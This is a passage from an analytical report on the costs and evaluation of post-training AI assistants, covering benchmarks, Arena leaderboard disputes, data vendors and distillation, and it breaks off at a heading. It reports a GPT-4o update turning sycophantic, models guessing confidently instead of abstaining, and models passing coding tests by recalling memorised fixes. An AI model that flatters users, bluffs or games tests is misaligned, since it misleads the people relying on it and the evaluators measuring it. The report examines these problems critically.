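OpenAI's usual tests didn't catch the update's sycophancy. Its automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy to confirm their impression. OpenAI released the update anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

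The ratings also came from the same people who wrote the prompts. Lambert mentions a question inspired by Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers. Separating the two jobs could reduce sycophancy, but the developer would have to pay for judgements that users give for free.

### Similar resources, different results

The leading companies can all buy data and computing at very large scale, yet their models differ greatly in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis (2025) measures this with a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. It explains that a test with no penalty for wrong answers gives companies a reason to train models to attempt every question. The main AA-Omniscience score therefore subtracts wrong answers from right ones and counts abstentions as zero. A model that is right with probability $p$ gains $p - (1-p)$, or $2p - 1$,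 on average by answering, so it should answer only when $p$ is above one half.

The firm also reports a hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{partial answers} + \text{questions not attempted}}$$

In autumn 2026 this rate was 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon. It was 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Astra ranked second on the share of all questions answered correctly, but it often guesses when it lacks the answer.

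A low rate isn't enough, since a model that refused every question would have a rate of zero. Gemini 4 Carbon had a main score of 54, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46, although it had the highest accuracy of any model then on the list.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | About 59% | About 5% | About 37% | 11% |
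| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | About 22% | About 10% | About 69% |

Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly but gave nearly five times as many wrong answers. These scores don't show what a company spent on post-training, but they suggest that what a developer chooses to reward matters a great deal. Changing a scoring rule to penalize wrong answers more than abstentions takes hardly any labour, although someone still has to supply questions with reliable answers.

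### The alignment tax

AI safety researchers use "alignment tax" to mean the money, time or capability a developer gives up to make a model behave as intended. If the tax is high, a developer who skips this work gains an advantage over one who does it.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues measured only the loss of capability. Scores fell on reading comprehension, common-sense reasoning and translation from French to English. The pretraining text that they mixed in to recover the loss entered the training objective as an extra term:

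$$\gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{pretraining data}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(x)\right]$$

The weight $\gamma$ sets how much the extra term counts. With this term, InstructGPT overtook GPT-3 on the common-sense test but remained behind on translation and reading comprehension. Strengthening the KL penalty instead worked less well.

The tax also seemed to depend on model size. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that RLHF badly damaged the general abilities of small models. After RLHF, the models with 13 billion and 52 billion weights did better on tests without worked examples and about as well as before on tests with them.

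Evidence from current models also suggests that reliability and capability can improve together. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate fell from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. (The firm revised the test in October, so these figures aren't comparable with GPT-6.2 Astra's 59 percent.) Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that fewer hallucinations also helped Argon match GPT-6 Astra on the firm's overall capability index. This is partly true by definition, because the hallucination test, AA-Omniscience, is one of the nine tests in the index. But Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Carbon also led on difficult reasoning and scientific work, so a model can guess rarely and still be highly capable.

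Newer models don't improve on every test. GPT-6 Astra did worse than its predecessor on a test of office tasks, where it took about half as many turns. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than the previous version on a test of questions about code, because it left out key facts more often. Neither loss can be attributed to reliability training, since much else changes between releases. Comparing InstructGPT with GPT-3 shows the effect of post-training more clearly, because InstructGPT started from GPT-3 itself.

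Whether reliability is worth paying for depends on the cost of a mistake. In one of Artificial Analysis's tests of legal work, a document that meets every criterion but contains a material hallucination gets no credit. Many law firms would presumably be just as strict.

The table above suggests that on 1,000 questions of the same difficulty, Fable 5.1 would give about 94 more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon and about 174 more wrong ones. If a right answer is worth $1 to a customer, Gemini 4 Carbon, the more cautious model, is the better choice once a wrong answer costs more than about 54 cents. Someone looking for ideas may lose almost nothing from a bad answer and so prefer the model that guesses. In medicine or law, one wrong answer could easily cost more than many right ones are worth.

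## How is the finished assistant judged?

Developers can ask people which assistant they prefer, or they can test how well each assistant does its work. Preferences are cheap to collect, but people can prefer an assistant partly for its style. Skilled people have to write good tests of the work, and others have to check them. In 2026 OpenAI withdrew support for two popular coding tests after engineers reviewed the tasks and found many of them faulty.

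The costs below are illustrative and mostly use the unit prices worked out earlier.

| Method | What it measures | Human work | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid side-by-side ratings | Which answer paid raters prefer | Reading pairs of answers, again for every new model | $1,200 for 385 judgements |
| Public votes on Arena | Which answer visitors prefer | Prompts and votes from visitors | No pay for voters |
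| AI judge | Which answer a model prefers | Checking a sample of its choices | About $1 for 2,048 comparisons, before checks |
| Reward-model benchmark | How often a reward model scores the better answer higher | Settling once which answer is better | $19,000 for 2,000 pairs |
| Expert rubrics | How many of the experts' criteria an answer meets | Writing, weighting and checking the criteria | About $900,000 at HealthBench's size |
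| Real use | Whether people get their work done | Users' time, and analysts to design the study | $150,000 for 1,000 paid hours of professionals' time |

### Paid ratings and public votes

In a paid side-by-side test, raters do the same work as in a training comparison, but the developer uses their judgements to measure the model. Estimating a win rate to within 5 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence, takes about 385 judgements. Estimating it to within 2 points takes about 2,400, which cost about $7,400 at $3.10 each. The developer chooses the prompts and raters, so it can make the test reflect the users it cares about, but it can also choose prompts that suit its own model.

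Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, gets similar judgements for free. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, the same assumption that underlies reward models, on a different scale:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Here $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two models' ratings. If A has 1,500 points and B has 1,400, the exponent is −0.25 and A should win 64 percent of their comparisons, ignoring ties. With a 200-point lead, A should win 76 percent, and with a 300-point lead, 85 percent. The formula can also convert a win rate into a lead, so a model that wins 640 of 1,000 votes against an opponent leads it by $400 \log_{10}(640/360)$, or about 100 points.

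Arena fits all the ratings together, so a win against a strong model counts for more than a win against a weak one, and two models that have never been paired can be compared through shared opponents. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the site's policy as of April 2026, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model appears on the leaderboard. With 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the margin of error is about 22 points either way. A 10-point lead, which means winning 51.4 percent of the time, could easily be due to chance.

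Length, formatting and an agreeable tone raise scores here just as they do in training comparisons. On Arena's scale, the length correction that Lee and colleagues made in 2023 would shrink one assistant's lead from about 63 points to 35. An evaluator can make this kind of correction by adding a term to the model:

$$\ln \frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{\ln 10}{400}(R_A - R_B) + \gamma\,(\ell_A - \ell_B)$$

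Here $P$ is the probability that A wins, $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the lengths of the two answers, and $\gamma$ measures how much voters reward extra length. The ratings then compare answers as if they were the same length. This can overcorrect, because an answer sometimes has good reason to be longer. Length and formatting are easy to count, but flattery isn't, and users in OpenAI's small trial liked the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

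*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes further and concludes that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users with typical questions, not how well a model does long and consequential work. This is a little too strong, since a voter who runs the code or already knows the answer is judging more than persuasiveness, but it is a fair warning about questions whose answers voters can't check.

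### The dispute over Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed criticism, based on 2 million votes on 243 models. At Lambert's figure of $5 to $20 per comparison, those votes would have cost $10 million to $40 million. The paper argues that a few large companies benefited disproportionately from this unpaid work.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" first criticises private testing. In a single month before the release of Llama 4, Meta had 27 unreleased variants on Arena, and a developer could publish the best score and drop the others. The advantage comes partly from luck. Suppose a developer enters 27 identical copies of a model and each gets 1,000 votes. The standard error of each rating is about 11 points, and the best of the 27 ratings will on average be about two standard errors too high, so the developer gains about 22 points without improving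 the model.

Arena replied that the effect is small and temporary. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that new votes after release remove the bias. The same rough calculation for 50 copies gives 14 points, so Arena's estimate is reasonable. Arena also objected that a claimed gain of more than 100 points came from a simulation in which the researchers chose the spread of scores arbitrarily.

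If the 27 variants differ in style, picking the one voters like most gives an advantage that lasts even after new votes remove the effect of luck. Arena considers this a useful service that helps developers find their best model. Its usefulness depends on how closely voters' tastes match what users need. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a reposted press report, Meta's Maverick model reached second place with a version that was "optimized for conversationality" and may have differed from the public one. Users were confused because the model they tried didn't seem that good. A critic quoted by The Decoder noticed small models with little knowledge of the world near the top of the rankings.

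The second complaint is about who receives Arena's data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2 percent of it and OpenAI 20.4 percent, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7 percent. Arena replies that open models make up 40.9 percent, and that the researchers' figure of about 9 percent leaves out open-weight models such as Llama. Most of this disagreement is about definitions, because Singh and colleagues count fully open-source models separately, at 8.9 percent. Adding the two groups gives 38.6 percent, which is close to Arena's figure.

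Training on more Arena data can help a developer's model do well on the kind of prompts Arena's visitors write. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training set from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. Arena rightly says that this isn't an Arena result, because ArenaHard has 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, but it is still decent evidence that a developer can train for the test.

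Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had entered its own models and thought Arena was showing them too rarely. Arena was defending its product. It has since adopted some of the paper's recommendations.

| Recommendation | Arena's policy in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, with no withdrawals | Developers can still withdraw unreleased models and see their results privately |
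| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit |
| Remove proprietary and open models at equal rates | No such rule |
| Choose pairings that reduce uncertainty fastest | Usually equal chances, with more for new and leading models |
| List every model removed | Public list of retired models |

The list matters because researchers found that 205 of the 243 models had quietly stopped appearing, while the official list had only 47. Arena also now marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. The new votes help correct a score that was high by luck, but a company with many variants can still choose the one that voters like best.

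### AI judges and reward-model benchmarks

An AI judge can compare two assistants on 2,048 prompts for about a dollar, at the $0.0006 per vote mentioned earlier. Paid raters, at $3.10 per vote, would cost about $6,300. The AI judge inherits some human biases and has others of its own, such as favouring whichever answer comes first, so someone has to compare a sample of its choices with human ones.

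Raw agreement can make a judge look better than it is. If one assistant wins nearly every time, two judges will agree often even if neither reads carefully. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. In *Human or Synthetic?*, two AI judges agreed on 84 percent of helpfulness comparisons, and two people agreed on 80 percent of a smaller sample. But kappa was only 0.44 for the AI judges, compared with 0.58 for the people. The AI judges' figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement of roughly 71 percent.

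Reward-model benchmarks test the model that scores an assistant's answers during training, not the assistant itself. Each item has a prompt, a better answer and at least one worse answer, and the reward model gets credit if it scores the better one highest. Deciding which answer is better in 2,000 pairs would cost about $19,000 at $9.40 a pair, and any number of teams could then run the test for almost nothing. The benchmark is a cheap way to reject a bad reward model before training, but it can't show how an assistant will behave when it is trained to maximise a good one's scores.

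### HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests medical answers against doctors' criteria. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a rival Chinese benchmark, reports that HealthBench has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians, with a median of 11 criteria per conversation. The physicians came from 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*.

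Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and a grader model decides whether the answer meets it. The score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible. In an invented example, a user describes chest pain. An answer earns 10 points for advising emergency care, 5 for asking about other symptoms and 3 for using plain language, but loses 8 for suggesting a wait until morning. An answer that recommends emergency care in plain language earns 13 of 18 points, or 72 percent. If it also says that waiting until morning would be fine, its score drops to 28 percent.

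If each criterion took a physician five minutes at $150 an hour, with 50 percent overhead, writing them all would cost about $910,000. This is a guess at the scale, not a reported cost. Grading one model's answers on every criterion would cost only about $490 at a cent per decision. As with the reusable graders discussed earlier, nearly all the cost comes before the first use. OpenAI has continued this approach with MentalHealthBench, a test developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts (*Introducing MentalHealthBench*, 2026).

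Even with good criteria, someone has to judge how much each one matters. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench for having physicians weight the criteria by hand without explaining why one mattered more than another. *GAPS* derives its own criteria from medical guidelines, which makes them easier to trace but presumably less useful on questions the guidelines don't cover.

The physicians' own judgements are also hard to use as a standard. In 94.1 percent of the cases examined in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), exactly two physicians judged whether an answer met a criterion, so most disagreements were ties. No physician judged the same case twice, so nobody can tell whether two physicians really disagreed or one was careless.

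The result also depends on which model does the grading. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) compared pairs of answers on HealthBench using three strong graders from different model families. All three reached the same verdict (win, tie or loss) on only 37.7 percent of pairs. Ties were the most common verdict, and a different decision on a single criterion can break a tie, so this figure overstates how much the graders disagreed on individual criteria. Even so, agreement this low is a poor basis for ranking two similar assistants.

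Better-written criteria can help a grader. *RubricsTree* (2026) reports that splitting broad principles for health advice into simple yes-or-no questions raised an automated grader's agreement with a panel of six experts from 0.43 to 0.79, measured by kappa.

### When the coding tests were wrong

Coding benchmarks seemed to avoid these problems, because a program can run tests on the answer. In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to fix a real problem in one of 12 open-source projects, and its fix is then run against tests it hasn't seen. To build the 2024 version, OpenAI had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems, about 5,100 reviews in total, and kept 500 of the problems.

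OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the audit mentioned earlier, which covered 138 problems that the company's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they found. In 35.5 percent of the problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, and in 18.8 percent they checked for features that weren't in the task description. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description didn't mention, so a correct fix that used another name would fail.

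The 59.4 percent fault rate applies only to the problems that o3 found hard, not to the whole benchmark. Still, the roughly 82 flawed problems make up 16 percent of the benchmark's 500. If none of them could be solved fairly, an honest score could hardly exceed 84 percent, and the best models had already reached 80.9 percent.

Models could also score by remembering material from their training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce some of the original fixes or problem statements. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task didn't clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from the project's release notes.

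OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then had to retract the recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731, and five engineers reviewed each flagged task, which added 1,430 reviews. The engineers found 249 broken tasks, while AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200. The agents helped narrow the search, but they missed faults that people caught, especially tests too weak to reject an incomplete fix.

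Passing the tests also doesn't guarantee that a project's maintainers, who decide what goes into it, would accept the code. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes without being told who had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. That allowance was large because the maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the human fixes that their projects had adopted. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and no model could revise its work after feedback, so current assistants may well do better.

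FrontierCode, a test from the coding-agent company Cognition, considers whether a maintainer would accept a change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks by more than 20 maintainers, who spent over 40 hours on each. Some criteria are blockers, and a change that fails one scores zero because a maintainer would refuse it. In one task, a model had to send all warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but wrote the remaining lines directly to the error output. The result looked the same on screen, but it would break if someone later changed where the function sends its text.

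To test the criteria, each author tries to pass with a deliberately bad solution, then writes a valid but unusual solution to see whether it fails unfairly. At $150 an hour with 50 percent overhead, 40 hours of work per task costs $9,000, or $1.35 million for all 150 tasks. The $9,000 is at least four times the usual price of an RL task.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) has larger changes, 43 percent more blockers and tasks from 55 percent more projects than the previous version. In 80 percent of tasks, the reference solution differs from the fix the project adopted, partly because reviewers kept finding subtle problems in the original fixes.

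| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 (Cognition's own) | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% |

The easier version made these models look much more alike than the harder one does. A month earlier, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) had promoted the company's own model with the 50 percent score, so Cognition deserves credit for publishing a test on which SWE-2 does so much worse. SWE-2 leads Kimi K3, the model Cognition built it from, by about 6 points on both versions, so the low score doesn't mean that SWE-2's training was wasted.

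### Measures from real use

A developer can also observe what users do after release, for example whether they rewrite an answer or accept a proposed change. This data is cheap and realistic because it comes from customers doing their own work, but it is hard to interpret. A user may accept a wrong answer because it looked right.

A planned study gives clearer results. In early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, although the best models could already solve 40 to 52 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. Those models are long out of date, but the method is still useful because it counts the time people spend prompting, checking and repairing, which a benchmark leaves out. The approach is expensive because participants have to do real work, and by the time the results appear, the model's developer may have released another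 model.

### Does judging steer spending well?

Developers decide what training data to buy largely on the basis of evaluations. Huxiu describes a team that drew its model's skills as a tree, with more than 20 basic abilities and 80 to 90 areas of work. Researchers added data to one branch at a time and checked which scores rose. This is a sensible way to avoid paying for data that doesn't improve the model, provided the tests measure something customers need. Huxiu also mentions reports of companies buying questions just to climb leaderboards, which would raise a score without making the assistant more useful.

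Vendors now sell both the tests and the training. *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026) reports that Mercor builds each business customer a benchmark from the customer's own standards and uses it as the starting point for post-training. A good argument for combining the two is that experts who know why an assistant fails at a job are well placed to write tasks that teach it. But a vendor that sells both profits when the assistant scores poorly before training and well afterwards. A customer could reduce this conflict of interest by having someone else write a second test that the vendor never sees.

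Reliability is much more expensive to measure than appeal. A buyer needs only about 100 votes to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that one assistant leads another by 100 Arena points. But if one assistant makes a serious mistake in 1 percent of tasks and the other in 0.5 percent, the buyer needs to test each assistant on about 4,700 tasks to have the same chance of detecting the difference. If an expert takes ten minutes to check each task, at $37.50 per task, the checking costs about $350,000 for both assistants.

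Few customers would pay that before choosing an assistant, so a developer that halves its assistant's rate of serious mistakes may get little credit for it. It can earn more by spending the same money on answers that people like at first sight. If 1,000 customers shared the cost, each would pay only $350. But they would have to keep the tasks private and pay experts to write new ones whenever the old ones leaked into training data.

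## Which developers can afford it, and can others copy the result?

Only developers whose assistants do hundreds of millions of tasks can easily recover the cost of the most ambitious post-training. A smaller team can make a good assistant for about $1 million if it starts from someone else's pretrained model and learns from other companies' assistants. Copying this way transfers a lot of skill but less of the reliability, and it helps least in languages and fields that the original developers neglected.

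### Why post-training favours scale

A developer pays for comparisons, rubrics and tasks once, no matter how many people then use the assistant. Suppose that a programme costs $F$ and lowers the error rate from $e_0$ to $e_1$, and that each error costs $L$. The programme pays for itself after

$$N = \frac{F}{(e_0 - e_1)\,L}$$

tasks. If a $5 million programme cuts errors from 4 to 3 percent of tasks, and each error costs $2 in wasted time or lost business, the average saving is 2 cents per task and the break-even point is 250 million tasks. An assistant that handles 100 million tasks a day gets there in two and a half days. One that handles 10 million a year would need 25 years, and its developer will have replaced it long before then.

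| Tasks over the assistant's life | Value of fewer errors | Programme cost per task | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $200,000 | 50 cents | $4.8 million loss |
| 250 million | $5 million | 2 cents | Break-even |
| 1 billion | $20 million | Half a cent | $15 million gain |
| 10 billion | $200 million | A twentieth of a cent | $195 million gain |

For the developer with 10 million tasks, the improvement is worth only 4 percent of what it costs. The table assumes that the developer receives the whole benefit of fewer errors, but much of it probably goes to users. A developer that receives a quarter of the benefit, through higher prices or extra customers, needs a billion tasks to break even.

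Scale also affects how far a developer goes after the first improvement. Suppose that a second $5 million cuts the error rate by only half a point, from 3 to 2.5 percent. This is worth $10 million to a developer whose assistant handles a billion tasks, which justifies the spending, but only $2.5 million to one with 250 million tasks, which should stop at 3 percent. Both companies can sell a usable assistant, but the larger company's makes a sixth fewer mistakes per task.

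Post-training needs fewer tasks to pay for itself where mistakes are expensive. If an error costs $200 instead of $2, the same programme breaks even after 2.5 million tasks. A small company that serves lawyers or insurers may therefore be able to afford very good post-training, if its customers will pay to prevent those mistakes.

### Other advantages of size

Large developers also buy on better terms. The best vendors favour them, and a company with many users can more easily justify paying extra for exclusive tasks. It can also afford to try several vendors, while a team with money for one contract has to keep the vendor it picked. Palazzolo, in *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion*, reports that some large developers, such as Anthropic, have tried lots of data start-ups.

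A big company can also give data its own department. In August 2026 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, made AI data a company-level division that finds, buys and checks outside data, according to Huxiu. A month later, Tencent put its chief AI scientist in charge of its data department to shorten the time between evaluating a model and changing its data.

User feedback is perhaps the hardest advantage for a newcomer to match. Suppose an assistant has 100 million conversations a day and asks users to choose between two answers in 1 percent of them. The developer gets a million free judgements a day. If users pick the better answer only 60 percent of the time, the earlier formula for noisy labels makes each choice worth 0.04 of a perfect one, compared with 0.46 for a judgement by InstructGPT's contractors. The million choices are then worth about 87,000 contractor judgements, or $270,000 a day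 at $3.10 each. An assistant with 10,000 conversations a day would get the equivalent of about nine contractor judgements a day.

This calculation generously assumes that users' mistakes are random, even though users in OpenAI's trial liked the flattering version of GPT-4o. Clicks also contain little information about how to do a complicated job. ByteDance once had less need than anyone to buy data, because its apps produced so much of it. But over the past year and a half it has made large, expensive purchases of outside data, partly because training now depends on private records of how people do their work.

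A developer without many users can buy records of user behaviour from companies that have them. Huxiu describes the founder of a profitable AI app whose friend at DeepSeek suggested selling the app's user data. The prices tempted the founder. Money can therefore partly replace a developer's own user feedback, though this doesn't help a developer that has neither.

### What Chinese developers buy

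The six largest Chinese AI developers reportedly spend about $500 million a year with American data vendors. Forbes published this figure on 5 August 2026, according to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk. EconoTimes reports in *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) that Forbes got the estimate second-hand, from two entrepreneurs in the data business who said executives at Tencent and ByteDance had given it to them. The figure covers data labelling in general, with no separate amount for RL environments.

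ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, published its own investigation in November. It linked nine vendors, including Mercor, Surge AI and Turing, to Chinese developers' work, but the evidence and the kind of work varied by vendor. According to EconoTimes, ChinaTalk reviewed data indicating that Mercor had sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba.

The known sales of individual vendors account for only a small part of the $500 million. Roko's Basilisk reports that Mercor gets about 2 percent of its revenue from Chinese developers, which would be $40 million a year at its June rate of sales, and that another vendor, AfterQuery, gets at least $50 million. The remaining vendors would have to account for more than $400 million. Huxiu gives a much lower figure for China's core budget for high-end data, between 1 and 2 billion yuan, or about $140 million to $290 million. Both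 figures could be right if much of the $500 million pays for simpler labelling, but the gap is a good reason not to rely heavily on either.

Even the higher figure, which averages about $83 million per developer, is modest by American standards. Hovde (2025), in *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, puts annotation spending at roughly $1 billion a year for each leading AI developer. The comparison leaves out what Chinese companies spend at home, where much of their annotation takes place. Wu (2025), in *Global data empires*, found that these companies tend to keep the work in-house or send it to labelling centres that local governments often help to run in smaller Chinese cities.

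Chinese developers go abroad for harder material because they have trouble buying it at home. Lambert visited most of the leading Chinese developers in spring 2026 and found "almost no data industry" like the American one (Dagher, 2026, *America Must Protect Its Training Data*). In notes quoted by the blogger bayesiansapien (2026), Lambert adds that the data on offer was relatively poor, so researchers spent a good deal of their own time building environments. Huxiu describes a 5-million-yuan order that passed through so many subcontractors that only 1.5 to 3 yuan was left for each item. In such orders, annotators may label the first 5 percent carefully and pad out the rest.

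Mercor plans to open an Asian office in 2027 and hopes to win Chinese developers as clients (Osawa, *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*). The founders of two competitors, Micro1 and Scale AI, have attacked Mercor's sales to China, while Mercor's chief executive denies helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models (Куликова, *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*). All three companies have a commercial interest in the dispute.

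Dagher wants the US government to bar such sales by extending its rules on Americans' personal data to training data made to order. He argues that this would be easier to enforce than limits on chatbots, because vendors have only a handful of well-known customers and four American companies hold more than 75 percent of the market. That is a fair point, but a ban would send business to vendors it doesn't cover. The Australian vendor Appen increasingly serves Chinese developers, as Palazzolo reports, and UniPat and other Chinese vendors are raising large sums. A ban would probably raise Chinese developers' costs for a few years without cutting them off.

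### Cheaper ways to make an assistant

In 2023 two projects tried to avoid buying annotation. At the software company Databricks, more than 5,000 employees wrote about 15,000 demonstrations for an assistant called Dolly. OpenAssistant relied on volunteers. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) describes 161,443 messages and 461,292 quality ratings from more than 13,500 people. If each message took five minutes and each rating took one, the work took about 21,000 hours and would have cost about $420,000 at $20 an hour.

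Both datasets were useful, and anyone could train on them. But few volunteers will come back every few months to judge the next model's answers, so goodwill didn't provide a steady supply of data. OpenAssistant stopped collecting data before the end of 2023.

In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) post-trained Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 models on public datasets, synthetic data and answers from other language models. They bought no human data and released everything they used. Their 70-billion-parameter model averaged 76.2 on their own set of tests, compared with 74.1 for Meta's post-trained version of the same model and 75.3 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lambert estimated in Interconnects that Tülu 3 cost more than $1 million and that Meta's post-training of the whole Llama 3.1 family cost more than $50 million.

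The two prices aren't quite comparable. Meta paid for a larger family of models and for research that others could learn from, and it had also paid for the pretrained model that Tülu 3 used. The averages also don't show where Tülu 3 did worse. Meta's version was better at following precise instructions (88.0 against 83.2), and the smallest Tülu 3 model scored slightly below its rival from Alibaba. Still, researchers without an annotation budget roughly matched a company that had paid for over a million comparisons.

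A team that wants to do this today can rent the training infrastructure. Thinking Machines Lab launched one such service, Tinker, in October 2025. Customers supply data and a training script, and Tinker trains a small set of extra weights for an open-weight model. Vendors' claims that such services are cheap usually refer to the computing, not the human labour. Training a small model on 10,000 short examples costs $3 by Wang and colleagues' upper estimate of $0.0003 per example, while paying people to make 10,000 comparisons at $9.40 each costs $94,000.

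Data vendors also offer to improve open-weight models. EconoTimes reports that Mercor's specialists prepared 1,928 tasks for post-training one of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models, and that the model's success rate on 480 separate tasks rose from 16 to 27 percent. Mercor sells this kind of work and reported the result itself. The gain is substantial if it holds up elsewhere, but the improved model still failed nearly three attempts in four.

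| Route | Who did the new human work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Dolly, 2023 | More than 5,000 employees | Staff time, amount unpublished |
| OpenAssistant, 2023 | More than 13,500 volunteers | Unpaid, worth about $420,000 at $20 an hour |
| Tülu 3, 2024 | Researchers | More than $1 million, by Lambert's estimate |
| Mercor's Qwen project, 2026 | Paid specialists | Unpublished, $0.4 million to $3.9 million at usual task prices |

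All these routes depend on someone else releasing a pretrained model, and such models may become harder to find. Since June 2026, Chinese officials have been discussing limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including open ones. They have decided nothing yet, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*.

### What distillation copies

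Distillation goes further than Tülu 3's mixture of sources, because the developer is trying to reproduce a particular model's abilities. The developer sends many prompts to a strong assistant and trains its own model on the answers. This is ordinary SFT, except that the assistant writes the answers instead of human annotators. A company that distils its own model can also use the probabilities the model assigned to the possible tokens at each step. An outsider normally sees only the text, and so gets less information from each answer.

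Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) built Stanford's *Alpaca* for less than $600. They started with 175 examples written by people, used an OpenAI model to expand these into 52,000, and trained a small Llama model on them. In the researchers' own blind test, Alpaca won 90 comparisons against the OpenAI model and lost 89.

That near-tie was misleading. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models with up to 13 billion weights on ChatGPT's answers. Crowdworkers rated about 70 percent of the copies' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge and problem-solving, the copies closed little of the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that the copied answers covered well. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its accuracy. Adding more copied answers helped much less than starting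 from a better pretrained model.

Later attempts at copying were more successful. In 2025 DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on answers from DeepSeek-R1 that included the full reasoning. It solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition, while a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone solved 47 percent. This does not contradict the earlier finding, because worked reasoning includes the steps to an answer, and Qwen was a much stronger pretrained model than those of 2023. By the start of 2025 Lambert considered distilling strong models a fundamental part of successful post-training.

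A strong assistant can also replace people who grade answers or write tasks. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek used Claude as a reward model by having it grade answers against a rubric.

A model's honesty about what it doesn't know is harder to copy. Suppose the original model knows the answers to 68 percent of a set of questions and the copy knows 40 percent. If the copy trains on all the original's correct answers, then for 28 percent of the questions it learns to state answers it doesn't know. This may teach it to bluff on new questions too. To avoid this, the developer has to find out what its own model knows, which text from the original can't show, and build training examples around that.

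Anthropic says that its safeguards do not carry over to copies. This is true of the filters that run alongside Claude, since they aren't part of its answers. It is less clear for habits such as refusing dangerous requests. In the 2023 experiments, copies of ChatGPT picked up some of its caution about toxic text. A developer that wanted Claude's refusals could copy them too, but one that only wants coding skill has little reason to do so. Anthropic adds in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that copying general reasoning can make a model more capable in dangerous fields even if few of the copied answers concern them.

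### The disputes of 2026

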